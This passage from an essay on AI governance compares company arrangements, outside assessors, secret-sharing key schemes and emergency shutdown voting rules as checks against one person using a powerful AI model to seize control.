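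Companies have already taken the more modest step of bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, which can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors could notice an executive secretly using a model if their agreed scope let them look, but they could not stop him. Their reports would help most where a board, a court or a government was ready to act on them.

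Cryptography could enforce a voting rule more directly. Secret sharing splits a digital key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five are enough to rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it. One version hides the key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each person a different point on the curve. Any three people can work out the parabola, and so the key, by combining their points, but two people can't because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two of the points.

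ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, requires at least three of seven designated outsiders to bring their keys before its staff can use the master key that protects the system. An AI project could lock its strongest model in the same way. But once three people had unlocked it, anyone with access to the running model might give it orders, so the rule would have to cover each major use as well as switching the model on.

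### How these arrangements compare with past regimes

The five features that might have kept one member of a regime from taking over can be applied to AI, with control of the AI system taking the place of control of armed force:

| Arrangement | Separate power bases | Body able to arbitrate | Fixed exit dates | What the others know | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Few among the founders; the trust is legally separate | The trust, through the board | One-year terms for trustees, none for founders | Founders see the work; trustees depend more on reports | Executives and staff |
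| OpenAI | Few, since the boards overlap | The foundation | None published for the chief executive | The safety committee and assessors see part of the work | The chief executive, though the committee can halt releases |
| One controlling owner | None | Courts and regulators | None | Mostly what he or the law lets them know | Managers he can replace |
| Several institutions with separate systems | Strong | Courts or a legislature, if all obey them | Each institution's own | Little, unless they inspect one another | Each institution |
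| Joint international project | Member governments | A council of members | Whatever the treaty sets | Much, if members' staff work there | Probably the host country |
| Outside assessors | Their reputation and their right to publish | None | The end of their contracts | Much, within an agreed scope | Not the assessors |

None of the companies sets a date by which its leader must leave, which is probably their greatest weakness compared with Mexico or Brazil. A fixed term for chief executives would give each new one a reason to revoke any access their predecessor had kept, though it would sometimes replace an able and careful leader with a worse one. A company could rotate control of the most dangerous uses without changing its chief executive.

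On paper, Anthropic's arrangement is better than one-owner control, mainly because the trust chooses directors whom the founders cannot replace on their own. OpenAI's foundation has wider formal powers, but the overlap between OpenAI's boards weakens those powers. A joint project with its data centres in several countries might do better than either, though nobody has built one.

### Courts, markets and emergencies

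Comparing companies with juntas may seem unfair, since a company has no army, its customers can leave, and courts and governments can overrule it. OpenAI's safety committee got its explicit power to halt releases from an agreement with California's attorney general, which shows that legal pressure can change who controls a company. Companies are much more accountable than Pinochet was, and as long as that remains true, a bad decision by their founders should usually be correctable.

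The protection is slower and narrower than it sounds, though. Meta settled only after years of complaints. Delaware law requires Anthropic to balance profit against the public benefit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Market pressure can also work against oversight, as it did in 2023, when investors and employees pushed for Altman's return rather than for a stronger board. If a company's AI became capable enough to help someone seize a state, a lawsuit would come too late.

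Speed is a better argument for leaving one person in charge. During a cyberattack, five people in different time zones might not be able to meet before the damage was done. The group could let any one member stop a system but require three to start it or expand its use. In the example above, at least one person would call for a necessary shutdown 99.97 percent of the time. But if each person also had a 10 percent chance of demanding a halt without good reason, the chance of an unnecessary halt would be 41 percent. A halt could expire after a few hours unless a majority renewed it.

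An arrangement that relies on shutting down an AI system works only where stopping it is safe. Shutting down a system while it is protecting hospitals from an attack could do more harm than leaving it running. The people who control such a system would have to agree beforehand on what it may do without asking them and who may change those rules during an emergency.
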